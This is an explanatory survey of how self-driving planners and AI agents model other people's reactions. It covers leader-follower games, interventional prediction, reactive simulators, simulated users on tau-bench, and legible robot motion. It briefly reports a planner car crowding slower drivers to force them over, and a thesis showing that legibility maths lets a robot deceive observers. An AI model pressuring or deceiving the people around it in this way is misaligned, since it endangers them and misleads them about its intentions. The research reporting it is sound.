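In a simulated highway merge, the car started behind a driver in the next lane. A car with only the lower level overtook the driver but never merged, while the two-level car did both. When stuck behind a slower driver in its own lane, one version of the two-level car drove up close to press the driver to move over, and changed lanes itself if that failed. Another version reached 144 km/h while overtaking, about 18 km/h above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues had rewarded the car for getting ahead, and they stress that its aggressiveness depends on the reward its designers choose.

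They also tested the follower assumption directly. Their planner's lower level normally ignores the influence term, which is the derivative of the driver's response with respect to the car's plan. When they added that term, the two-level car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and the cars collided. In another test, a single-level planner with a two-second horizon approached a driver who held a steady 24 m/s. At each step it predicted that the driver would accelerate out of the way, and it eventually braked abruptly. The drivers in these tests were programmed, so the tests show that the assumption can cause a crash but not how often it would on a road.

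A planner can also hedge by treating the driver as noisily rational. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the probability of each response is proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the response's value to the driver and β represents confidence in the model. If yielding is worth 4 more to the driver than refusing, the predicted chance of yielding is 98% when β is 1 and 77% when β is 0.3. In their overtaking scenario, the car passed the driver when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

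The car can estimate β while driving. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) solves the game twice, once with the driver leading and once with the driver following. The car then updates its beliefs about the driver's role and β from what the driver does. A safety filter uses these beliefs to take over from the planner when a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. Traditional filters guard against anything the driver could physically do, so they intervene too often. This one guards only against responses that the game model rates as reasonably likely. If neither role explains the driver's actions, β falls, more responses count as likely, and the filter returns to guarding against anything the driver could physically do.

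On recorded traffic, this filter was less conservative than the traditional kind. But its guarantee is weaker, because a driver who has behaved predictably so far can still do something the filter has just ruled out.

### "I think that you think"

The driver's best move depends on what the car will do, which depends on what the car predicts the driver will do, and so on without end. Every planner has to stop this regress at some point.

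Predict-then-plan leaves out the driver's reaction to the car. A leader-follower planner includes one reaction and assumes the driver won't consider what happens after it. The upper level of Fisac and colleagues' planner lets the car and driver keep reacting to each other, but only for five seconds.

Limited-depth reasoning, which economists call level-*k* reasoning, stops after a fixed number of rounds. In the made-up merge, a car that expects no reaction moves over by 0.5. The driver's best response is to slow by 0.33, and the car's best response to that is to move over by 0.67. The car's next moves are 0.72 and 0.74, and they converge to 0.75, its move at the Nash equilibrium. Further rounds change nothing there, so nobody has to decide how many rounds people think through.

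The table compares the results for the car, first with a driver who reacts as modelled and then with one who never reacts.

| What the car assumes | How far it moves over | Its reward if the driver reacts | Its reward if the driver doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver won't react | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Both choose at once, in equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| The car leads and the driver follows | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

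The leader's plan is best if the driver follows, but in this example it earns only about 0.02 more than the equilibrium plan. If the driver doesn't react, it earns half as much as the equilibrium plan. Different rewards would give different numbers, but unlike the equilibrium plan, the leader's plan always relies on the driver's response changing with the car's own move.

Equilibrium planning has its own difficulty when there are several equilibria, as at the four-way stop. Repeated best responses find one of them, but which one they find can depend on the starting guess about who will go first.

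The computation grows exponentially with the number of road users. Fisac and colleagues limited themselves to one car and one driver. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the car maps who is interacting with whom and treats only a few road users as players. In simulated intersections, this took far less computing than a game with everyone and caused less needless waiting than a series of two-player games.

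The methods so far differ in how they reason about a driver's reward, and most of them take for granted that the driver cares only about their own trip. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, drops that assumption. It expresses how much someone cares about another person as an angle θ, and the person then maximises

cos θ · (own reward) + sin θ · (other's reward)

Social value orientation is an angle that describes how people weigh their own outcomes against someone else's. At 0° they care only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at negative angles they will accept a loss to make the other person worse off. If letting a car in leaves a driver 2 points worse off and the car 10 points better off, a driver at 0° refuses, but anyone above about 11° yields. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues brought the measure into self-driving research in 2019, with a car that estimates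 each driver's angle from how they drive. His thesis, *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments* (Schwarting, 2021), studies robots that predict people's intentions and implicitly communicate their own.

An estimated angle may help a car tell who will make room, but it only changes the rewards in the game. The regress remains, so the planner still has to solve the game by one of the methods above.

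### Best responses in ten rounds

For years, planners based on game theory made little use of the best forecasting models. In December 2025, *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues) combined the two in a system called Bayesian Iterative Best Response, or BIBeR.

A learned forecasting model first produces five possible paths for each nearby road user, with probabilities, and without regard to what the car will do. A separate program generates 128 candidate paths for the car. BIBeR then goes through ten rounds in which each participant, beginning with the car, re-weights its own paths in response to everyone else's current weights. A path scores well for progress and comfort and badly for colliding with, or coming close to, paths that others are likely to take. The update is

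new weight = old weight · exp(c · R)

where *R* is the path's score and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the car's confidence that this road user reacts as the game predicts. Nobody invents new paths along the way, so BIBeR can only choose among futures that the forecasting model and the path generator have already supplied.

BIBeR uses a confidence value, *c*, to handle doubt about whether others will respond to the car. The car compares each road user's actual movement with two earlier predictions, the original forecast and the version adjusted by the rounds of best response. By Bayes' rule, *c* rises when the adjusted version was closer and falls when the original was. If two observations in a row are each four times as probable under the original forecast, *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.06. The lower value changes how much the car discounts a path on which the driver holds their speed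 and crowds it. If that path has a score of −2, a single round at full confidence cuts its weight to 14% of what it was, while a round at a confidence of 0.06 leaves it at 89%. The car therefore falls back toward predict-then-plan when a driver isn't responding.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR on nuPlan and on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult, hand-built scenes, 30 of which are lane changes in light to heavy traffic. The fairest comparison is with SPDM, the planner that supplies BIBeR's candidate paths. On its own, SPDM picks among the same paths assuming that everyone else will hold their speed. The scores below are out of 100 and come from simulations where a learned model drives the other cars.

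| Test | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes (interPlan) | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Hard scenes (nuPlan) | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| Broad validation set (nuPlan) | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Random scenes (nuPlan) | 89.50 | 86.50 |

BIBeR gained about 10% on lane changes, where it also beat the best of the other planners by almost 16 points. But there were only 30 scenes, so its lead over SPDM equals two scenes going from total failure to a perfect score. In routine driving, it did slightly worse than the planner that ignored reactions.

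The gain also depended on how the test simulated the other cars. Many tests control them with a simple formula for following the car ahead, so they react to the planner, but not much like human drivers. In that traffic, a version of BIBeR that first discards unsafe paths by assuming constant speeds scored 84.53 on lane changes, compared with 84.07 for SPDM. Reasoning about reactions helps only if the reactions in the test resemble the ones the planner expects, so a planner's score depends partly on the simulator.

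Rounds of reasoning after the first made little difference. On the random scenes, with the simpler traffic, BIBeR scored 61.88 before the first round, 89.89 after one, 90.43 after two and 90.92 after ten. The first jump overstates the value of thinking about others, because before that round the car hasn't ranked its own paths and happens to pick a very timid one. The nine later rounds are better evidence, and together they added about one point. That suggests shallow reasoning is enough for ordinary traffic, though Distelzweig and colleagues don't report the same test for lane changes, where more depth might matter.

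Replacing BIBeR's forecasting model with one that predicts everyone's paths jointly lowered its score on the full interPlan set from 55.59 to 49.37. This is more surprising, because joint prediction should suit an interactive planner. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes one outcome of the encounter, such as the other driver passing first, and BIBeR then has to follow it even if another outcome would be better for the car.

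The confidence estimate made driving safer, especially in lane changes. It raised the score for time to collision, which measures how close the car comes to a crash. But confidence can fall only after a driver has failed to respond, and a response takes time to show. After braking at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, a driver is 1.5 cm behind where they would have been at a steady speed. After a full second, they are 1.5 m behind. So the car may be well into its merge before it has clear evidence either way.

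## Can other people's reactions be learned from recorded data?

Sadigh's planner derived a driver's reaction from an estimated reward, and the game-based planners also relied on assumptions about how drivers reason. Self-driving companies have years of recorded traffic in which drivers react to each other. They can train a neural network on those records and use it to predict reactions directly.

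In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, mostly from Waymo, built a neural network to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Their training data covered 19 million traffic scenes, or 18 years of continuous driving. In each scene they picked one vehicle, A, at random and trained the network to predict where the other vehicles went. In 95% of cases the network received the map, everyone's recent movements and A's actual future path. In the other 5% they left out A's path, so the network also learned to predict the other vehicles' movements without knowing what A would do. A planner can then replace A's recorded path with one its car is considering.

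The difference between the two forecasts measures how much A influences B:

D(s_A) = Σ p(s_B | s_A) · log₂ [p(s_B | s_A) / p(s_B)]

Here *s_A* is A's path, and the sum runs over B's possible paths. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it is zero if knowing A's path doesn't change the network's prediction for B. Its average over A's possible paths is the mutual information between the two drivers' paths, which Tolstaya and colleagues used as an interactivity score.

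Suppose car A cuts in front of car B one time in five. B brakes 90% of the time when A cuts in and 2.5% of the time otherwise, so it brakes 20% of the time overall. The divergence from B's overall behavior is 1.65 bits when A cuts in and 0.2 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.49 bits. For two cars on different streets, the average would be close to zero.

Knowing A's path reduced the average forecasting error by 10% on Waymo's data, but by only 0.8% on Argoverse, a public benchmark. The score also helped identify which vehicles mattered to the self-driving car. When a model could consider up to four vehicles, it predicted the car's own path better using those with the highest scores than using the nearest ones.

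Tolstaya and colleagues studied only the forecast. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts a network of this type inside a planner. The system generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, forecasts how everyone else would respond to each, and scores the results with a cost function learned from human driving. Its choices were closer to those of human drivers when the forecasts took the car's plan into account than when they ignored it.

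The interactivity score was sometimes high for pairs of drivers who weren't influencing each other. In one scene, two cars in parallel lanes slowed down together because the traffic light ahead had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledged that their network can't distinguish correlation from causation. A planner that relied on the network might predict that braking would slow the car in the next lane.

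### Drivers merge when they expect to be let in

Conditional prediction gives the probability of a reaction when the action appears in recorded data. Interventional prediction gives the probability of that reaction if the car is made to take the action, regardless of what would normally lead to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first as P(yield | merge) and the second as P(yield | do(merge)).

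Suppose the logs contain 200 openings in a busy lane. A courteous driver who always yields is behind 100 of them, and a driver who yields 20% of the time is behind the other 100. Human drivers can often tell which is which, perhaps because the courteous driver has already slowed down, so they take 90 of the first 100 openings and only 10 of the second 100.

| | Courteous follower | Reluctant follower | Total |
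|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Merges by human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Followers who yield to those merges | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Followers who would yield if a car merged every time | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The logs show followers yielding after 92% of merges, but a car that merged every time would see only 60%:

P(yield | merge) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.92

P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.60

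The two calculations differ only in how they weight the followers. In the first, 90% of followers are courteous because human drivers chose the openings, while the second uses 50%, the share in traffic as a whole.

The 92% figure is right for a car that chooses openings as well as human drivers do. But a planner without access to the cue would treat every opening as 92% safe, including those that human drivers avoided. In the earlier merging example, an overestimate of 4.5 percentage points made a bad merge look worthwhile, and here the overestimate is 32 points.

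More logs of the same kind would only make the 92% estimate more precise. Recording what the drivers noticed would help more. If the logs include whether the follower had eased off, a network can learn separate rates for the two groups. But the rate for reluctant followers, which matters most for safety, would be estimated from only ten merges, and the logs may miss some cues, such as a nod. Deciding at random whether to merge would also reveal the 60%, but nobody could responsibly run that trial on a public road.

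### Forecasts that use the future

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) identified another way conditional forecasts mislead in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. The query contains the car's whole future path, and in recorded traffic the later part of a path often reveals how the other driver behaved earlier. For example, a car that accelerates all the way across a junction could usually do so because the other driver gave way. A network that receives the full path can therefore predict from the start that the driver will yield, as if the driver already knew the car's plan.

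Tang and colleagues showed this in a simulation of two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car travels at 8 m/s. The robot car starts at 5 m/s and accelerates hard to 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the manoeuvre, the driver sometimes didn't yield, or yielded but began braking much later than forecast.

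In a correct interventional forecast, what the car does in seconds three to six can't affect what another driver does in the first two. Tang and colleagues tested for this with Shapley values, which measure how much each part of an input contributes to a result by averaging the change from adding it over all combinations of the other parts. They applied the test to the first two seconds of predictions from Trajectron++, a leading forecasting network. The car's path in those two seconds reduced the average error by 0.0148, its path in the next two by 0.0049, and its path in the last two by 0.0044. The second and third values should have been zero, and they became zero when the researchers blocked the input channel that leaked future information.

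Blocking the leak also made the network score worse on recorded data. Its advantage over a version that ignored the car's plan, measured by how probable each rated the true paths, fell from 13.4% to 4.8%. The network with the leak scores better on logs because every recorded car was already reacting to the traffic around it, so each car's path contains hints about the others' paths.

Removing the leak wouldn't fix the merging example. The follower was courteous before the merge began, so a network could follow the order of events and still forecast 92%. Tang and colleagues consider following the order of events only a basic requirement, since a planner may also try paths unlike anything in the logs. They suggest adding a detector for such paths, so that the planner can't exploit forecasts based on little data.

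### One forecast for each driving intent

A planner that compares hundreds of paths would need too much computation to forecast reactions to each one separately. INTERACT, the September 2026 system by Distelzweig and colleagues, makes five forecasts per planning step. It relies on the idea that other drivers respond mainly to what a car is evidently trying to do, such as merging early or hanging back, and much less to its exact path.

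INTERACT combines the available lanes with different target speeds, then selects five distinct four-second paths to represent the car's possible intents. For each path, a network called SMART generates the surrounding traffic half a second at a time, much as a language model generates text word by word. After every step, the program overwrites the car's own movement with the next piece of the intended path.

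Distelzweig and colleagues call this method conditioning, but it fits Tang and colleagues' description of an intervention, because the simulated drivers respond only to what has already happened. The method still can't correct for cues missing from the logs used to train SMART.

The program then uses a search procedure called the cross-entropy method to improve each path against its own forecast. It tries 24 variations in steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, generates new variations around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. Each variation loses points for straying from the original path, since the forecast might no longer hold. Without this penalty, the search exploited forecasts that no longer applied. The car made faster progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on hard nuPlan scenes and 6.7 points on interPlan's lane changes.

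INTERACT scored 85.28 on the hard nuPlan scenes and 89.07 on the lane changes, beating the best version of BIBeR by 2.28 and 4.54 points. On random nuPlan scenes, it scored slightly lower (92.48 against 93.01). TerraZero, a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself, scored much higher on the usual 80 interPlan scenes (70.87 against 58.29) but lower on the full set of 335 (71.31 against 79.11).

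Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the value of anticipating reactions more directly, by swapping the forecasts while keeping the rest of the planner the same.

| Forecast of other vehicles | Hard nuPlan scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, responds to the car's plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Learned, ignores the car's plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant speed | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Accounting for other people's reactions to the car's plan made no difference in the hard scenes but raised the score on lane changes by more than four points, mostly because the car made faster progress. Reactions should matter most in lane changes, though this result again comes from only 30 scenes.

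### Do forecasts change the plan?

INTERACT uses its forecasts explicitly. Other systems use a single network trained to turn observations directly into driving actions, and good driving doesn't show that such a network forecasts anything. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined three networks: one trained to imitate human drivers, one trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a vehicle's future position from a network's internal activity.

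They then changed that activity, either to place another vehicle in the car's path or to correct a mistaken forecast, and checked whether the car's plan changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. Because the researchers altered the forecast themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But they read the new plans with a probe instead of having the cars drive them, and in over a third of cases the plan stayed the same.

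The forecasts often came too late to help. In near-collisions, the imitating network's signal for the dangerous vehicle became clear only in the last second. The network trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to examine. Networks also drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. They had apparently learned to use other cars as cues for their own driving, which works in recorded traffic because other cars are nearly always present.

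### Testing with traffic that reacts

Closed-loop evaluation tests an agent in a setting where others respond to its actions. The simplest driving simulators instead replay a log, so the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes where the original driver didn't, the replayed car behind may drive into it.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the self-driving car departs from its recorded path, for example by changing lanes or stopping. When the other vehicles' recorded movements were replayed, the car collided in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers chose departures that put pressure on nearby drivers, so the rate would be lower in ordinary driving. But replay can't show whether those drivers would have made room.

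Simulated drivers that follow simple rules do respond, but they are often too accommodating. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, along with the fact that replay greatly overstates how aggressive people are. Tests with replay therefore favour timid planners, while tests with rule-based drivers favour pushy ones. INTERACT was tested with nuPlan's standard reactive traffic, which is rule-based, so some of its faster progress may depend on unusually accommodating drivers.

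Rules can also make simulated traffic less polite. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) called the lack of realistic opponents a "chicken and egg" problem, because testing an interactive car requires other interactive drivers. Isele gave each simulated driver two random thresholds for how far the merging car had moved over, one at which the driver starts to react and one at which the driver yields. Depending on the thresholds, a driver may ignore the car, let it in, or speed up to block it and then back down.

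Waymo's challenge invites researchers to build simulators that learn realistic traffic from recorded data. Entrants receive about one second of a recorded scene and simulate up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds, updating each one ten times a second. A simulator scores well if its simulated traffic suggests that what really happened was probable, based on features such as speed and the distance between vehicles. Entrants must keep the model that drives the self-driving car separate from the one that drives everyone else, so that engineers can later replace the first with their own planner.

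During scoring, however, the entrant's models control both the car and the traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simulator can then coordinate the two to avoid collisions, which it can't do when the car is driven by a planner it doesn't control. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) reports that existing simulators are biased toward scenes where they control every vehicle, and proposes retraining them on scenes where they control only some.

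More realistic simulated drivers can also be worse at driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with cars that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored higher for realism, measured as resemblance to recorded traffic (0.755 against 0.725), but it collided more and completed fewer trips. So a high realism score doesn't show that simulated drivers will respond sensibly to an unfamiliar move.

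### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that acts on its forecasts also changes the data it will learn from next. Suppose a fleet of cars merges only when its model predicts that at least 80% of followers will yield. It starts with the forecast of 92% and merges into every opening, but only 60% yield. After retraining, the model predicts 60% and the fleet stops merging. The fleet then collects no new data on merging, so it never learns that half the followers would always have let it in.

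Researchers call it performative prediction when using a forecast changes the behaviour or data it describes. This is a familiar problem in public services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging automated forecasts in hospitals, courts and schools as interventions, by what happens when staff use them. A hospital alert that leads to early treatment may prevent the illness it predicted, and then look like a false alarm in the records.

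An online platform can also raise the measured accuracy of its predictions by pushing users toward the behaviour it predicted for them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how this can happen even though the platform understands its users no better than before.

### From simulated drivers to simulated users

Language models learn partly from recorded conversations, in which people also adapt what they say to the other person. A support worker may offer store credit instead of a refund mainly to customers who already sound easy-going. In the transcripts, most customers would accept the offer, but an agent that made it to everyone would probably meet more resistance.

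A customer service transcript preserves most of what the worker read before replying, so it may leave out less than driving data does, though it can omit a customer's history or tone of voice. Companies can also choose at random which of two replies a customer receives, and so measure the effect of the reply directly. Such an experiment is safer than one on the road, because an unsuccessful offer of store credit does far less harm than an unsuccessful merge.

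Before an agent meets real customers, developers often test it with another language model playing the user. This test is closed-loop because the simulated user responds to what the agent actually writes. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that few researchers had yet directly compared simulated users with real ones. Two studies in 2026 did so on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and shop customers.

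In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The agent appeared to perform better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did.

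Simulated users were easier to serve because they gave complete information early and rarely got angry. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. It also tried a new approach more than twice as often as people did, while people were more likely to complain. Like the accommodating drivers in rule-based traffic, these simulated users let an agent succeed with behaviour that real people might not tolerate.

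Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users overstated an agent's success with people on some tasks and understated it on others. On 18 shop tasks chosen to cover all levels of difficulty, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans. Its average with simulated users was close to this, at 50%, only because the opposite errors cancelled out. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. On tasks where it always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

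Chance may explain part of that last gap. The researchers ran each task five times with simulated users, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance less easily explains why the results also depended on which model played the user. Over all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did.

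Simulated users also represented some people worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between the agent's success with simulated and real users, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%, so a developer who tested only with simulated users could overlook the people the agent was failing.

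Using a more capable model doesn't reliably solve this. Zhou and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people, including in how they judged the agent afterwards. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models weren't consistently more humanlike. In a small trial, the researchers instructed a model to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

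The human results have limits too, since the participants were paid to play a role and had no real order or flight at stake. They also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring, judging 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the same agents still do better.

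## How can an agent make its intentions easy to read?

The planners described so far try to predict what people will do. The people around a robot also try to predict what it will do, and the robot can help them by moving in a way that shows where it is going. For example, a driver who can tell early that a car is going to merge has more time to make room.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a robot's motion can be easy to read. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

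Moving as people expect can conflict with making an intention clear. If two cups stand close together, a robot that reaches straight for one moves as people would expect, but at first they can't tell which one it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read it.

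### Two goals and a detour

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal, the observer considers how much of a detour the motion so far would be:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

Here *C* is the cost of the path so far, and *P(G)* is the probability the observer gave goal *G* beforehand. *V_G(Q)* is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from the robot's current position *Q*, and *V_G(S)* is the lowest cost from the start *S*. The bracket is therefore the extra cost the robot has taken on if *G* is its goal.

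Suppose cost is distance. A robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and two objects, equally likely to be its goal, are at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). The hand moves straight toward the right-hand object. When it reaches (0.33, 1), it has made no detour if its goal is the right-hand object, and a detour of 0.30 if its goal is the left-hand one. The observer therefore gives the right-hand object a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.30), or 57%.

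If the hand instead swings out to (0.8, 1), the detour adds 0.13 to the straight path to the right-hand object, or 0.81 to the straight path to the left-hand one. The probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand object rises to 66%, and its path there is only about 4% longer than the straight one.

The legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, *G\**, over the whole motion:

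legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight *f(t)* can be the time remaining, so that early moments count most. Suppose the hand moves forward one unit per second and we record the observer's estimate at the start and after each second, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The straight path scores 0.56 and the exaggerated one 0.60.

A planner can start from the straight path and raise this score through small adjustments, as Sadigh's planner did with the car's reward. Exaggeration, an old technique in animation, emerged from the optimisation without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it in.

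The result depends on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If detours counted five times as heavily, the same two positions would give probabilities of 81% and 97%. So the robot needs a fairly accurate idea of what its observers consider efficient.

### Do people read the motion correctly?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects. Each character made one direct reach and one exaggerated reach. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that viewers couldn't follow the person's gaze.

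Some viewers knew the goal, drew the motion they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated direct reaches 0.8 points higher than exaggerated ones. Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for earlier correct guesses and nothing for wrong ones. They averaged 6.75 for exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

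Both differences support the theory, but they were small. The type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

The theory also failed for HERB. Viewers found its direct reach no more predictable than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different motion. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to reach from above. A single formula for efficiency can't match all of these expectations.

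*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot instead of watching videos. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Participants could start collecting as soon as they worked out which cup the robot was reaching for.

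Every participant worked with legible, predictable and merely functional motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything, but its path may twist and turn. The researchers varied the order of the three and made every reach take the same amount of time. The crucial test was the third cup in each round, when the remaining cups were close together and far from the robot.

Participants coordinated best with legible motion and worst with functional motion. Some thought the functional robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them. The researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several functional paths, so the comparison probably makes ordinary functional motion look worse than it is. Legible motion's advantage over predictable motion is more informative because the researchers optimised both.

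Participants also rated the legible motion as more predictable, contrary to the theory. They seem to have assumed that they had expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. In a follow-up study where participants didn't need to work out the robot's goal, they rated the direct motion as more predictable, so exaggeration does little to help observers who already know where the robot is going.

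### How much exaggeration is too much?

According to the formula, more exaggeration is nearly always better. In the two-goal example, swinging out as far as (3, 1) would raise the probability that the right-hand object is the goal to 84%, but the path would be 89% longer, and a real observer might conclude that the robot was broken.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with seven versions of a dot's path, ranging from direct to wildly exaggerated, and collected 297 usable responses. Moderate exaggeration made the goal much easier to infer, but beyond a certain point more exaggeration didn't help. They then showed 90 other people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the wildest version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't represent that belief because it assumes the robot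 is pursuing one of the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be while maximising legibility.

Clutter also limits legibility. Suppose the robot is heading for a third object at (0, 3), between the other two. Moving straight ahead to (0, 1) raises the probability of the middle object only from 33% to 35%. Swinging to either side would make an outer object look more likely, so the straight path is the most legible one available. Obstacles cause a different problem. In one simulated scene, the planner's path passed closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because this made the goal clearer.

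More recent work builds legibility into policies that robots learn from demonstrations. These policies often use diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a path. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one with an adjustable setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion, through 0 for direct motion, to 1 for the most legible. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) make the choice automatic. The robot exaggerates its motion if another object lies in an elliptical zone around its route, and otherwise moves efficiently.

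Both teams scored the resulting paths with formulas based on the robot's position relative to the goals. Shi and colleagues acknowledge they still need to test their method with people. Given how viewers responded to HERB and to the wildest paths, a good score is weak evidence that people will understand the robot.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports results with people in shared control, where a person steers while the robot infers their goal and helps them reach it. Legible motion shows the person what the robot has inferred, so they can correct the robot or let it take over. It reduced participants' effort by 27% but lengthened the average task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

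Sometimes no motion will make a robot's goal clear enough. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend that the robot then explicitly yield or ask for clarification.

### Talk is cheap

An agent that can use language could announce its goal. Game theorists call this cheap talk if sending the message uses no resources and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie.

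At the four-way stop from the first section, a car that plans to go does best if the driver waits, since they would otherwise collide. If the car plans to wait, it does best if the driver goes, since they would otherwise both waste time. In both cases the car benefits when the driver knows its real plan, so the driver can believe what it announces. But if the car and the driver both announce that they are going, they still haven't settled who goes first.

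Now suppose that when both wait, each gets a reward of 2 instead of 0. A car that plans to wait then also prefers the driver to wait, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The car would announce "I'm going" whatever it planned, so the driver learns nothing from the announcement.

Motion can be harder to fake because it uses up time or space. In the two-goal example, swinging out to (0.8, 1) adds 4% to the robot's trip if it is going to the right-hand object, but 26% if it is actually going to the left-hand one. The observer's 66% depends on this difference. Inching into a junction is similarly hard to fake, because a car that intends to wait would have to give up some of its safety margin to do it.

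*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a doctoral thesis, extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot can deceive an observer if doing so justifies a 26% detour.

A language-model agent can also back up its words by agreeing to lose something if it doesn't follow through. For example, an agent buying a used bicycle could pay the seller a $20 deposit that counts toward the price but is lost if nobody turns up. This is more convincing than a promise to collect the bicycle today, which any time-waster could make, because the deposit costs a serious buyer almost nothing but costs a time-waster $20.

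### Cars that talk to each other

*Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cars controlled by language models could coordinate in plain English. A later version of the study is titled *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

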